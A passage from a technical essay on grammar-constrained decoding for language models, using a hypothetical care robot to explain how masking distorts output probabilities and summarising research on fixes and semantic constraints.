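All four models got more problems right with the grammar, but they also produced far more translations that ran and gave a wrong answer. Without the grammar, Prover9 returned an error for most failures, and a program could have responded by asking the model again. Most failures with the grammar ran without an error, so a program would have had no such signal. The share of gemma2-27b's executable outputs that were correct fell from about 60% to 53% with the grammar.

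The grammar also raised gemma2-27b's executable outputs from 64% to 99% on a second task, turning 1,000 arithmetic word problems into equations, but its correct answers went from 31% to 30%. The correct percentages on FOLIO may overstate how often the models' formulas are right, since a wrong formula can lead to the right verdict by luck.

Some outputs still failed to run under the grammar. One reason is that it accepted the same predicate with different numbers of arguments. The relevant rules, slightly simplified, are:

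```
atomic    ::= predicate "(" terms ")"
terms     ::= term | term ", " terms
predicate ::= any capitalised name
```

FOLIO problems cover different subjects, so the grammar can't list the predicates in advance, and the model makes up its own names. The `terms` rule allows one or more arguments after any predicate name. A model can therefore write `Fallen(alice)` in one premise and `Fallen(alice, kitchen)` in the next, and Prover9 rejects the combination. A context-free grammar can't prevent this, because it can't keep the number of arguments consistent for each name when the supply of names is unlimited. The care robot's grammar avoids the problem by having a separate rule for each of its four predicates.

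A fixed vocabulary would also prevent some of the wrong answers. If a model writes `Fallen` in a premise and `HasFallen` in the conclusion, Prover9 treats them as unrelated predicates, runs without an error and finds that the conclusion doesn't follow. Raspanti and colleagues don't say how many wrong answers arose this way. FOLIO's quantified formulas are much harder to write than the robot's literals, so a model that translates simple reports into a fixed vocabulary would probably have a lower error rate than the table shows.

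Simpler tasks give better results. Chavan tested five small models, all of which reached 100% schema validity under constraint, and also scored the content of their outputs. With XGrammar, the models' average content scores rose from a range of 0.77–1.00 to 0.94–1.00. Much of the improvement came from correcting format errors that had lowered the content scores. On a receipt, two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required a number. The constraint forced them to write numbers, which were correct.

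Constrained decoding did not repair an omission in a task that required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search, with or without the constraint, and scored 0.2 out of 1 each time. The schema required at least one call, so a single call was valid. Requiring two would have forced a second call here, but also on every request that needed only one. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

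Only six of the study's 14 tasks came with expected values to compare the content against. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.943 under XGrammar because it scored 0.2 on one task and 1.0 on the other 13. The study shows that an omission can survive the constraint, but it is too small to show how often that happens.

### Valid descriptions of the wrong task

FOLIO compares only the final verdicts, so it can't show whether the formulas were right. Research on planning can, because it compares the symbols directly. Planning problems are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the available predicates and actions, much like the care robot's vocabulary and plan library. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, and a program called a planner searches for actions that lead from the starting state to the goal.

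A planner can solve a well-formed problem that has nothing to do with the user's request. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) therefore tests whether two problem files mean the same thing. Its algorithm turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds to the goal everything that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and looks for a way of renaming the objects that makes the two graphs identical. The test was applied to descriptions of stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct.

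That gap includes errors that a vocabulary grammar would have prevented. The models often assigned objects to types that the domain file didn't declare, apparently because they had seen other versions of the same domains in training. When Zuo and colleagues ignored these types, accuracy rose considerably.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) later separated the two kinds of error in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They checked every problem file against its domain file for unknown predicates, wrong numbers of arguments, undeclared objects and wrong types, which are roughly the errors that a typed vocabulary grammar excludes. If a file failed this or a later check, the model could try again, up to three times in all. On 60 Planetarium problems, every final file from gpt-4.1-mini parsed and passed the vocabulary check, but only 26.7% meant the same as the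 reference. That figure rose to 41.7% with one worked example in the prompt.

Many of the errors were in the starting state. In the ball-carrying tasks, for instance, the most frequent complaints were about where a ball was, whether the robot was holding it, and whether a gripper was free. Like the care robot, a PDDL planner treats a fact missing from the starting state as false. If the model omits the fact that the gripper is free, the planner has to plan for a robot that can't pick anything up.

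Newer and larger models have nearly closed this gap on the same benchmark:

| Model | Same meaning as the reference | With one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

This is the best evidence that a strong model can translate text into a fixed vocabulary with very few errors. It applies to tidy input, though. Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and often closely follow the wording of the predicates, while people in a care home speak less predictably. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen parts of it in training. Even if the 60 problems were typical, a run without errors would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 5%.

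Rosa and colleagues also tested harder problems in PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers, durations and quantities to minimise. Between 93% and 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed every check the system could run without a reference file, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. The researchers warn against reading the difference as an error rate, because two different files can both describe the task well.

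One of their examples, from gpt-4.1-mini, is clearly an error. In the text, a rover had to collect a soil sample, send back the results and recharge as few times as possible. The model's file included the sampling goal but not the instruction about recharges. The file parsed and used the vocabulary correctly, and a planner solved it. The same language model also accepted the file when asked in a separate call to compare it with the text. As with Alice's refusal, the model had dropped a condition on how to act, and the remaining symbols made sense without it.

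### When the model translates an image

A care robot could also get its beliefs from a camera, with a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) judging which predicates are true. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested this by turning each predicate into a yes-or-no question, so that `holding(bowl)` became "Is the agent holding a bowl?" A planner then used the answers as its description of the world. The model can easily answer such a question wrongly, even though it can hardly give an ill-formed answer when only two are permitted.

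The full test used the five open models that did best in a screening of 21. On average, the planner completed 46% of tasks with coloured blocks and 5% of tasks in a simulated household. When the same models chose the actions themselves, they completed 34% of the household tasks.

The figures for individual predicates show where the household judgements went wrong. GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested for comparison, gave these percentages of correct answers at three levels of task difficulty:

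| Predicate | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| ontop | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| inside | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| nextto | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| open | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| reachable | 49% | 42% | 63% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. Some of these questions are hard to answer from a picture, because whether something is within reach depends on the robot's arm and the camera angle. But the researchers also gave the models the true values of predicates outside the camera's view, which a real robot would not have. GPT-5.2 was the newest model in the test, and later models may do better, as they did on Planetarium.

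Small error rates add up. A single task could require as many as 120 of these judgements. If each were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all 120 would be right in only 30% of tasks. The care robot judges only ten literals, but at 95% accuracy each, all its beliefs would be correct only 60% of the time. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports the same effect on real robot arms, one of which used six predicates with 11 possible combinations of predicate and objects. The vision-language model classified predicates correctly much more often than the robots completed their plans, partly because one wrong truth value can make a plan fail.

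False negatives and false positives also have different consequences. Merler and colleagues found that when a model wrongly denied a condition for an action, the planner could reach a dead end, and when it wrongly confirmed one, the robot kept attempting an impossible action. In the care robot, a wrong "no" for `fallen(alice)` leaves Alice without help, while a wrong "yes" calls someone out unnecessarily.

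A camera may provide no evidence for `refuses_help(alice)`, because people usually refuse help by saying so. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't see a refusal would leave the robot with the same beliefs as the omission traced above, and the robot would call for help for everyone it believed had fallen.

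## Can the constraint itself cause errors?

Someone tells the care robot, "Alice fell during the fire drill." The correct translation is `fallen(alice)`. An unconstrained language model may produce `fire_drill` instead, which the validator rejects because the robot has no such predicate. Under the mask, the same model may write `fire(kitchen)`. The validator accepts that, so the robot evacuates anyone it believes to be in the kitchen and leaves Alice on the floor.

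### Masking one token at a time

To see where the fire comes from, suppose that the model writes a single literal in two tokens. It starts with `fire` with a probability of 0.6 and with `fallen` with a probability of 0.4. After `fire`, it gives 0.95 to `_drill` and 0.05 to `(kitchen)`. After `fallen`, it always continues with `(alice)`. Multiplying along each path gives the first column of figures:

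| Output | Writing freely | Conditioned on a legal output | Masked at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire_drill | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| fire(kitchen) | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| fallen(alice) | 40% | 93% | 40% |

To condition correctly on a legal output, one would drop `fire_drill` and divide the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.43. The mask, however, removes nothing at the first step, because both `fire` and `fallen` can begin a legal literal. If the model picks `fire`, the mask then removes `_drill` and raises `(kitchen)` from 0.05 to 1. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, picks `fire` and so reports a fire every time.

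This distortion comes from local renormalisation: the mask rescales the probabilities at each step without considering what the model would write next. An exact method would weight each token by its chance of leading to a legal output:

```
P*(v | x, y) = P(v | x, y) · L(x, yv) / Σ P(u | x, y) · L(x, yu)     the sum runs over all tokens u
```

Here L(x, yv) is the probability that the unmasked model, given the prompt x and the text y followed by v, would finish legally. It is 0.05 after `fire` and 1 after `fallen`, which gives weights of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, as in the table. Masking in effect sets L to 1 for any token that has a legal continuation, however unlikely. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) points out that making that continuation rarer doesn't change the masked result. If the model gave `(kitchen)` a probability of only 0.0001,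 the masked model would still report a fire 60% of the time.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *The Parser Already Knows*. Their grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. A model that picks every digit at random should produce each of these 17 strings equally often, but under the mask it writes 00000 half the time.

### When the distortion is large

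Researchers usually measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the correct and the masked probability, taken over outputs drawn from the correct distribution. It is zero if the two distributions agree, and 0.63 in the fire-drill example. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove that for any probability p of an illegal output, there is a model and a list of permitted outputs for which the divergence is at least of this order:

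```
ln( 1 / (1 − p) )
```

The proof constructs a model much like the one in the example. The model starts with a certain token with probability p and then almost always continues illegally. Masking gives the one legal output on that branch a probability of p, although its correct probability is close to zero.

Ye and colleagues prove only that the bias occurs in some model, although they conclude that it is universal. A simulation by Melcer and colleagues shows that masking can be harmless even when almost every string is prohibited. Their simulated model writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When they prohibited 25 of the 27 possible strings, leaving AAA and BAA, masking matched the correct distribution. When they prohibited only the eight strings that start with A other than AAC, the divergence was 0.38. AAC should have come up once in 19 outputs, but it came up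 in a third of them because the model still chose A as the first letter a third of the time.

The distortion depends on whether the permitted tokens differ in how likely they are to lead to a legal predicate. In the robot's grammar, any probability the model gives to `has_fallen` causes no distortion at the first step, because the mask blocks `has` and scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens evenly. Probability given to `fire_drill` causes a lot, because its first token is legal. An engineer might reduce the problem by choosing predicate names that don't begin common longer names, or by listing the predicates in the prompt so that the model rarely generates anything else.

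Letting the model write freely once and masking only the retry doesn't avoid the distortion. In the example, the free attempt yields `fire_drill` 57% of the time, and the masked retry then reports a fire 60% of the time. Another 3% of free attempts report a fire directly, so the robot gets a false report 37% of the time overall. If both attempts use greedy decoding, the robot always gets the false report.

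### Drawing again until the odds are right

Rejection sampling, which discards illegal outputs and tries again, exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities for the legal outputs. In the example, it takes 2.3 attempts on average. Under greedy decoding it never finishes, because the model would write `fire_drill` on every attempt.

Park and colleagues (2024) called the goal of matching the correct distribution "grammar-aligned decoding" and proposed an algorithm for it, ASAp. As Melcer and colleagues describe it, the algorithm records every illegal output it encounters and subtracts that output's probability from each step that led to it. After the model has generated `fire_drill` once, the probability of starting with `fire` falls from 0.60 to 0.03. Rescaling then gives the correct distribution, 7% for `fire` and 93% for `fallen`.

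The example makes the algorithm look better than it is because it has only one illegal output. A real model could also write `fire_alarm`, `firefighter` and thousands of other strings, and ASAp has to find them one by one. Özgü and colleagues tested it on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, with a limit of 100 samples per grammar. On 11 of them, ASAp was further from the correct distribution than plain masking, and it took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking. With a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, a single output took about 84 minutes.

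AprAD, a method from Melcer and colleagues, saves time by not starting again from the beginning after an illegal output. It updates the probabilities as ASAp does, then keeps as much of the text as the new probabilities justify. In the fire-drill example, it would keep `fire` 12% of the time (0.07 divided by 0.60) and otherwise switch to `fallen`. The overall chance of `fire(kitchen)` would then be about 10%, close to the correct 7%.

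They also asked Mistral-7B for short texts that avoid a given vowel, which is hard for a model that writes in tokens. Asked to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", the masked model produced misspellings such as "computionl modeles" because it kept starting words that needed the letter and then had to finish them without it. ASAp returned only "History of Intelligence", while AprAD produced a readable paragraph.

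DISC, the method of Ye and colleagues, draws an output under the mask and then accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is the share of probability that the mask left at each step, multiplied over all steps. This chance is 1 for `fallen(alice)`, since the mask removed nothing, and 0.05 for `fire(kitchen)`. If DISC rejects all of its first K draws, it makes K new ones and picks one with probability proportional to its chance of acceptance, so it always returns a legal output.

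Here are the chances of a false fire report in the example, calculated from the published procedures:

| Method | Chance of fire(kitchen) |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with a mask | 100% |
| Sampling with a mask | 60% |
| One free attempt, then a masked retry | 37% |
| DISC with K = 2 | 17% |
| AprAD | 10% |
| DISC with K = 4 | 8% |
| Rejection sampling | 7% |

Ye and colleagues tested DISC on lists of four to six million titles. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B had to name the encyclopaedia entry that best fitted a query. It scored 0.340 without a constraint, 0.600 with an ordinary mask and 0.735 with DISC at K = 4. Part of DISC's gain over the mask may be noise, because DISC at K = 1 scored 0.640 when, according to the paper, it should do only as well as the mask. For models that other researchers had already fine-tuned to retrieve documents, the gain over masking was smaller, from 0.616 to 0.640.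 DISC took nearly four times as long to run at K = 4 as at K = 1.

The care robot can avoid sampling altogether because its vocabulary is so small. Ye and colleagues mention that software could score every permitted output with the unmasked model and choose among them, but they rule this out for large lists. The robot has ten literals and "none", so if each message holds one literal, the software scores only 11 short strings. If a message can hold several literals in a fixed order, there are still only 1,024 possible messages, and many share their opening tokens. Scoring them all gives the engineer the correct distribution. The engineer can also select the most probable legal message, which in the example is `fallen(alice)`.

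### Estimating what comes later

Larger vocabularies need an estimate of L, the chance of finishing legally. Özgü and colleagues get one from information the grammar engine already has. Their method, SHIM, first lets the model write 1,000 outputs without a mask. For each token, it records the token itself, the position in the grammar, how much of the current word the model has written, and whether the whole output was legal. A small statistical model learns from these records to predict whether an output will be legal. During generation, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

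On the 14 binary-number grammars, the simplest version that used all these features reduced the average divergence from about 0.16 to 0.04 and beat masking on 12 of them. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because masking more often led the model to produce long outputs. It also beat masking on three of four SQL queries, but did worse on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables.

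SHIM looks less suited to the care robot, because its estimate depends on the state of the grammar and not on the sentence. After "The kitchen is on fire", the token `fire` nearly always leads to a legal literal, but after the sentence about the drill it rarely does. An estimate averaged over many sentences would be too low for the first and too high for the second. The published tests also measure only how closely SHIM follows the model's own probabilities, so they don't show whether its outputs are more often correct.

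Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) did measure correctness in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. They start from sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several outputs in parallel and gives each a weight that falls when the mask removes a lot of probability. The method regularly replaces low-weight outputs with copies of high-weight ones. With four parallel outputs, it would reduce the chance of the false fire report from 60% to about 19%.

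Their own contribution is a better choice of token at each step. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate the language model. It is simple enough that software can add up the probabilities of all its legal continuations exactly, which gives an estimate of L. They tested this on 500 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had to turn into SQL:

| Parallel outputs | Correct with a mask | Correct with look-ahead |
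|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.1% |

On function calls, look-ahead with 16 parallel outputs raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.6%. Most of this improvement came from generating several outputs and reweighting them, and with a single output, look-ahead made results worse. Look-ahead took 3 to 10 times as long as unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, while masking took 1.08 times as long.

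Dang and colleagues also built a less compute-intensive mask that blocks any token that would leave the model unable to finish within the token limit. With four parallel outputs, the model produced a complete, valid JSON call in 95.3% of cases with the ordinary mask and in every case with the stricter one, which was hardly slower.

### Training the model for its grammar

The *GrammarRL* method of Tuccio and colleagues changes the model instead of the decoding. For each training input, the model writes three outputs under the mask. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the most probable finished one, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores all four without the mask, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

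The score has two parts. One is the average log-probability of the output given the input. In the fire-drill example this average is −1.75 for `fire(kitchen)` and −0.46 for `fallen(alice)`, so training would make the model more likely to start with `fallen`. The other measures how well the frozen model can reconstruct the input from the output, so it penalises outputs that lose information. It might discourage the care robot's model from leaving out a refusal, since nobody could guess "wants nobody called" from `fallen(alice)` alone.

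These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all under a grammar and on a scale from 0 to 100. The first task uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the others use F1:

| Task | Greedy | Beam search | Greedy after GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into sign-language glosses | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Sorting research abstracts | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
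| Finding names in text | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

The average gain over greedy decoding was 9.8 points across three model sizes. Both parts of the score are necessary. When Tuccio and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on reconstruction, its score for finding names fell to 59.7. They trained each configuration once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Generation is as fast as before, but an engineer has to repeat the training whenever the grammar changes.

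Their comparison with sampling methods shows that correcting the mask's distortion of the model's distribution does not always improve results. On the gloss task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a method that drew ten outputs and corrected for the mask scored 30.2, compared with 33.9 for plain greedy decoding. On the research abstracts, the same method beat greedy decoding by 44.2 to 38.6. The correction restores the model's own preferences among legal outputs, which can also be wrong.

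### When no legal output is true

Suppose someone says, "Alice took someone else's pills." The robot has no predicate for this, so without "none" in the grammar, the model would have to report something that the sentence doesn't support. If the unconstrained model puts 96% of its probability on `took` and other illegal tokens, 2% on `fall`, and 2% on the other legal tokens, the mask raises `fall` to 50%.

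None of the repairs above would help here, because they all aim for the distribution conditioned on a legal output, and in this case every legal output is unfounded. The grammar needs a "none" option, and the model has to assign it a high probability when no predicate applies, since the mask permits "none" but doesn't make it likely.

Even when the grammar includes "none", the model can start a literal that it has no correct way to finish. Suppose the sentence is "Carol has fallen", where Carol is a visitor and the grammar allows only the names `alice` and `bob`. The model starts with `fallen(` with probability 0.9 and with `none` with probability 0.1. After `fallen(`, it gives 0.98 to `carol`, 0.015 to `alice` and 0.005 to `bob`.

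| Output | Conditioned on a legal output | Masked at each step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85% | 10% |
| fallen(alice) | 11% | 67.5% |
| fallen(bob) | 4% | 22.5% |

When the mask blocks Carol's name, the model can no longer output "none", so the robot gets a report about the wrong person. With correct conditioning, the model would usually output "none". That would avoid a false belief, but Carol would still get no help unless the vocabulary had a constant such as `visitor`.

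Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, found the same kind of problem in programming. They tested a mask that permits only TypeScript code with correct types but doesn't support some valid features, including calls to functions defined later in the program. In one task, a model without the mask called a helper function named `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards. With the mask, the model wrote `is`, was blocked from completing the name, and wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

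Such cases were common enough to affect the overall results. The six models solved more problems without the mask in nearly every setting. For example, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without it and 72.3% with it. The mask's type checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that a small model wrote without the mask. When Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen to write code that the checker accepts, its score with the mask rose by about five points, closing about half the gap.

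They then tested a configuration file format that a grammar can describe completely. With the complete grammar, constrained decoding beat free generation by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. When they removed features from the grammar, correctness fell by as much as 97%. An incomplete vocabulary may do more harm in the care robot, though nobody seems to have measured it, because a programmer can often write the same program without the missing feature, while the robot's model usually has no other way to express a missing predicate.

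### Answering before reasoning

A grammar that permits only literals also prevents the model from working anything out in writing. For example, the model might be given this sentence about Alice and Bob, "One of them is at the stove and the other has fallen, and Bob never cooks." The answer is `fallen(bob)`, but the model has to choose the name immediately after `fallen(`. Without the grammar, it could first write that Bob never cooks, so Alice must be at the stove, and then use that to pick the name.

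Tam and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that several models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON or another fixed format, although the format helped on some classification tasks. Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer. The company behind Outlines replied that the study had used different prompts for free and structured answers. It repeated three tasks with comparable prompts and a structure that put the reasoning first, and structured answers scored slightly higher on all three. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its objection about field order matches what Tam and colleagues observed.

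Later methods let the model reason without grammar constraints. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies the grammar only between markers that enclose the formal answer, and reports gains of up to ten percentage points on mathematical and logical problems. In draft-conditioned decoding, proposed in 2026, the model writes a complete draft without constraints, then generates the formal output under the grammar with the draft in its context.

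Both approaches would suit the care robot. Its grammar could allow a sentence or two of free text before the literals, and ordinary code could remove that text before the message reaches the agent. The agent would still receive only legal literals, so the containment argument would still hold. Reasoning first should also reduce the distortion from masking. A model that has just written "there was only a drill, but Alice fell" is less likely to start its answer with `fire`. The response would be slower, though, because the model has to write more tokens.

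### Evidence that constraints help

A mask often improves accuracy despite these problems. In the encyclopaedia test by Ye and colleagues, the ordinary mask raised the score more than their subsequent correction did. Chavan's small models also scored higher on content with XGrammar than without it. Larger models have less to gain because they make fewer formal errors. In the tests by Raspanti and colleagues, the largest model did no better on arithmetic problems with a grammar than without one.

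Applying the grammar during training as well can help further. GraFT (2025) translates English into temporal logic. Its training excludes the tokens the grammar forbids at each step, so the model only learns to choose among legal ones. This addresses local renormalisation at its source, because training adjusts the masked probabilities themselves. For the fire drill sentence, training on the correct answer would directly raise the probability of `fallen` relative to `fire`, the choice that decides the masked output. GraFT reports 5.49% better end-to-end translation on average than earlier systems. Unlike GrammarRL, it needs examples with correct translations, which the designer of a care robot would have to write for the robot's own predicates.

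## Can stronger constraints check meaning as well as form?

The care robot's grammar accepts a message that puts Alice in both the kitchen and the bedroom. To exclude this message during generation, the designer needs a constraint on its meaning. Several recent systems enforce such constraints token by token.

### Rules that a grammar can't state, or can state only case by case

An ordinary grammar can enforce the rule that each person is in at most one room if every message gives Alice's location first and Bob's second, with at most one entry for each. The rule leaves 576 of the 1,024 possible messages. If the literals may come in any order, the grammar must keep track of which people already have a location. It must then distinguish four combinations for two people and more than 10^15 for 50. Su, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *FactorSpec*, describe similar growth for records that may refer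 only to identifiers declared earlier, where an automaton may need a separate state for every possible set of declared identifiers.

No context-free grammar is enough if the names are open-ended. Suppose the robot learns of visitors through a new predicate, as in `visitor(carol)`, and later literals may name only residents and declared visitors. The grammar would have to match each later "carol" to the declared one, and do the same for names of any length. An attribute grammar can do this because it attaches values to grammar symbols and passes them along as the text grows. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses one to carry a symbol table, a list of the names declared so far. For the robot, `visitor(carol)` would add "carol" to the table, and the `person` rule would look names up there.

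An ontology can supply further rules. As *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains, a disjointness axiom specifies that two classes share no members, while domain and range axioms specify what kinds of things a relation connects. A domain axiom doesn't forbid anything by itself. If `in` has the domain Person, then `in(kitchen,bedroom)` implies that the kitchen is a person, which is a contradiction only if the ontology also defines the kitchen as a room and Person and Room as disjoint. Subclasses inherit disjointness, so if fallen persons are a subclass of Person, `fallen(kitchen)` is a contradiction too. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (2024) uses this inheritance to avoid asking a model about pairs whose disjointness already follows from the ontology.

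The one-room rule also requires the designer to state that the kitchen and the bedroom are different rooms, because OWL, the usual ontology language, allows two names to refer to the same thing. Without that statement, if each person has one room and Alice is listed in both, a reasoner infers that the kitchen is the bedroom.

Other rules come from the particular home. If Bob uses a wheelchair and the bedroom is upstairs, the designer might exclude `in(bob,bedroom)`. Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2025), in *SEM-CTRL*, write rules of this kind in a logic-based grammar notation and combine them with a search over possible next tokens. Here is what each kind of rule would do to the robot's mask:

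| Rule | Text so far | What the rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| Declare visitors first | visitor(carol),fallen( | every name except alice, bob and carol |
| One location per person | in(alice,kitchen),in( | `alice` |
| Persons and rooms are disjoint | fallen( | `kitchen` and `bedroom` |
| Bob can't get upstairs | in(bob, | `bedroom` |

### Asking whether a legal ending remains

Some tokens break no rule yet but make a violation unavoidable. After `in(alice,kitchen),in(bob,bedroom),` the token `in` is harmless in itself, but there is nobody left to locate. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, therefore test whether any completion can still satisfy the rules:

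```
completable(text) = there is a continuation z such that text + z satisfies the rules
```

The user supplies a grammar and a set of pruners, which are functions that remove rule-breaking outputs from a set of outputs. ChopChop works out the set of all completions of the current text, applies the pruners, and checks whether anything is left. There may be infinitely many completions, so it stores them as a finite graph with loops. For the robot, one step would look like this:

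```
text so far       in(alice,kitchen),in(bob,bedroom),
proposed token    in
next literal      in(alice,kitchen), in(alice,bedroom), in(bob,kitchen) or in(bob,bedroom)
after pruning     nothing
result            reject the token and let the model pick another
```

In an example from Nagy and colleagues, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and has written `1+2`. It cannot add a plus sign next, because that would make the even number 2 one of the terms. It can add another 2, because the sum could still become `1+221`.

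They tested ChopChop on two kinds of task. In the first, a model had to rewrite a short program as an equivalent one, and the pruner kept only programs that a set of algebraic rules could derive from the original. In the second, the model wrote TypeScript functions, and the pruner removed programs with type errors. Each model attempted ten rewriting tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures, for 50 and 360 runs. These are the numbers of successful runs, with a prompt that asked the model to mark where its rewritten program began and ended:

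| Task and model | No constraint | Grammar only | Grammar and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| Rewriting, CodeLlama 7B | 13 | 23 | 41 |
| Rewriting, CodeLlama 13B | 13 | 15 | 38 |
| TypeScript, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 214 | 126 | 274 |
| TypeScript, CodeLlama 7B | 308 | 289 | 339 |
| TypeScript, CodeLlama 13B | 259 | 236 | 319 |

The gains are large, but in both tasks the constraint nearly matched the definition of success. A rewritten program succeeded if it was equivalent to the original, and the pruner enforced that equivalence. A TypeScript program succeeded if it compiled, whether or not it did what the user asked. The care robot's designer can't write down the correct message in advance, because it depends on what someone is about to say.

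Most of the remaining failures were runs that never finished. In one program constrained only by the grammar, a model declared a variable constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would allow the declaration and block the change. Nagy and colleagues report that models rarely recover from such conflicts and may fill the rest of the output with blank space or comments.

The check added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token, depending on the model, task and temperature. For comparison, CodeLlama 13B took 81 milliseconds to produce a token without constraints. For the two-person home, an engineer can avoid this delay by listing all 1,024 messages in a fixed order, deleting those that break a rule, and compiling the rest into a finite-state machine. Each path through the machine then leads to a legal message, and looking up a mask is as fast as before.

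Rules about quantities are harder to check. Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop's graphs suit the structure of a program better than the values of its variables, since every value would need its own symbol. AGDecode passes questions about values to an automated solver. In one C program, it let the model read from an array only because an earlier line had checked that the array existed. Sometimes a solver can't decide whether to allow a token, and the designer must choose between rejecting it and continuing in the hope that a later check will decide. A robot could safely let the model continue as long as the message passes a complete check before the agent receives it.

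### A world model in place of the parser

Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, observe that a parser already keeps a very simple model of what the text has established. They replace the parser with a constraint engine that keeps a richer model. The engine lists the legal next tokens and updates its state after the language model selects one. In chess, the state is the position on the board, and a token is legal if it begins or continues a legal move.

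Nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters played a total of 900 games against the chess program Stockfish with the constraint and 900 without it. Without the constraint, 897 games ended because the model attempted an illegal move, on average after about five moves. With it, no model made an illegal move, but the models lost 898 games by checkmate and drew two.

Restricting the models to legal steps helped much more on logical proofs. The models had to prove that three pigeons don't fit into two holes if no two may share one. None of the nine models managed this in 50 attempts each without the constraint, but every attempt with it succeeded. Each step of such a proof combines two known clauses into a new one, and the engine allowed only clauses that follow. For instance, from (1), (−1 + 2) and (−2), the model could derive only (2) or (−1).

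In a proof, random legal steps must eventually reach the contradiction if the engine also bars repetitions, because there are finitely many clauses and this proof method is complete. The care robot's reports are more like chess, where random legal moves lose, because a report's being legal does not make it likely to be true.

The engine also slowed down as its model of the world grew. On proofs with four pigeons and three holes, one language model produced 24.7 tokens per second while writing a proof of 126 clauses, but only 5.5 while writing one of 627 clauses. Ma and Hu could complete such proofs only after they also forced the language model to choose the shortest available clauses.

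### When one rule depends on several choices

Checking rules separately can miss a dead end. Suppose each resident of a larger care home must have their own bedroom. Alice, Bob and Carol can each take room 1, 2 or 3, and Dave can take room 1 or 4. If the model starts by giving Dave room 1, any two of the others can still have different rooms, so a check on pairs finds no problem. But only two rooms are left for those three people. An exact check would have allowed Dave only room 4.

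FactorSpec makes such exact checks. Su and colleagues compared it with a checker that considers each constraint separately. With the separate checker, 12% to 64% of the trip and meeting plans reached dead ends, while FactorSpec completed every plan. FactorSpec ran at 95% to 107% of XGrammar's speed with up to 64 requests at once, but it used about eight processor cores for each GPU.

Su and colleagues also compared the finished plans with reference answers:

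| Planning task | Valid under FactorSpec | Matches the reference | Best match without the joint rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 100% | 98–99% | 13.6% |
| Meetings | 100% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Calendar slots | 100% | 67.4% | 36.3% |

The trip rules determine almost every token, so they practically give the model the answer. A meeting problem has many valid schedules, and the model has to choose among them. A schedule that differs from the reference can still be usable, so 85% isn't an error rate. But the more options the rules allow, the less we can judge the model's choice by its validity. The one-room rule allows 576 messages, whatever someone says to the robot.

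### A comparison from programming

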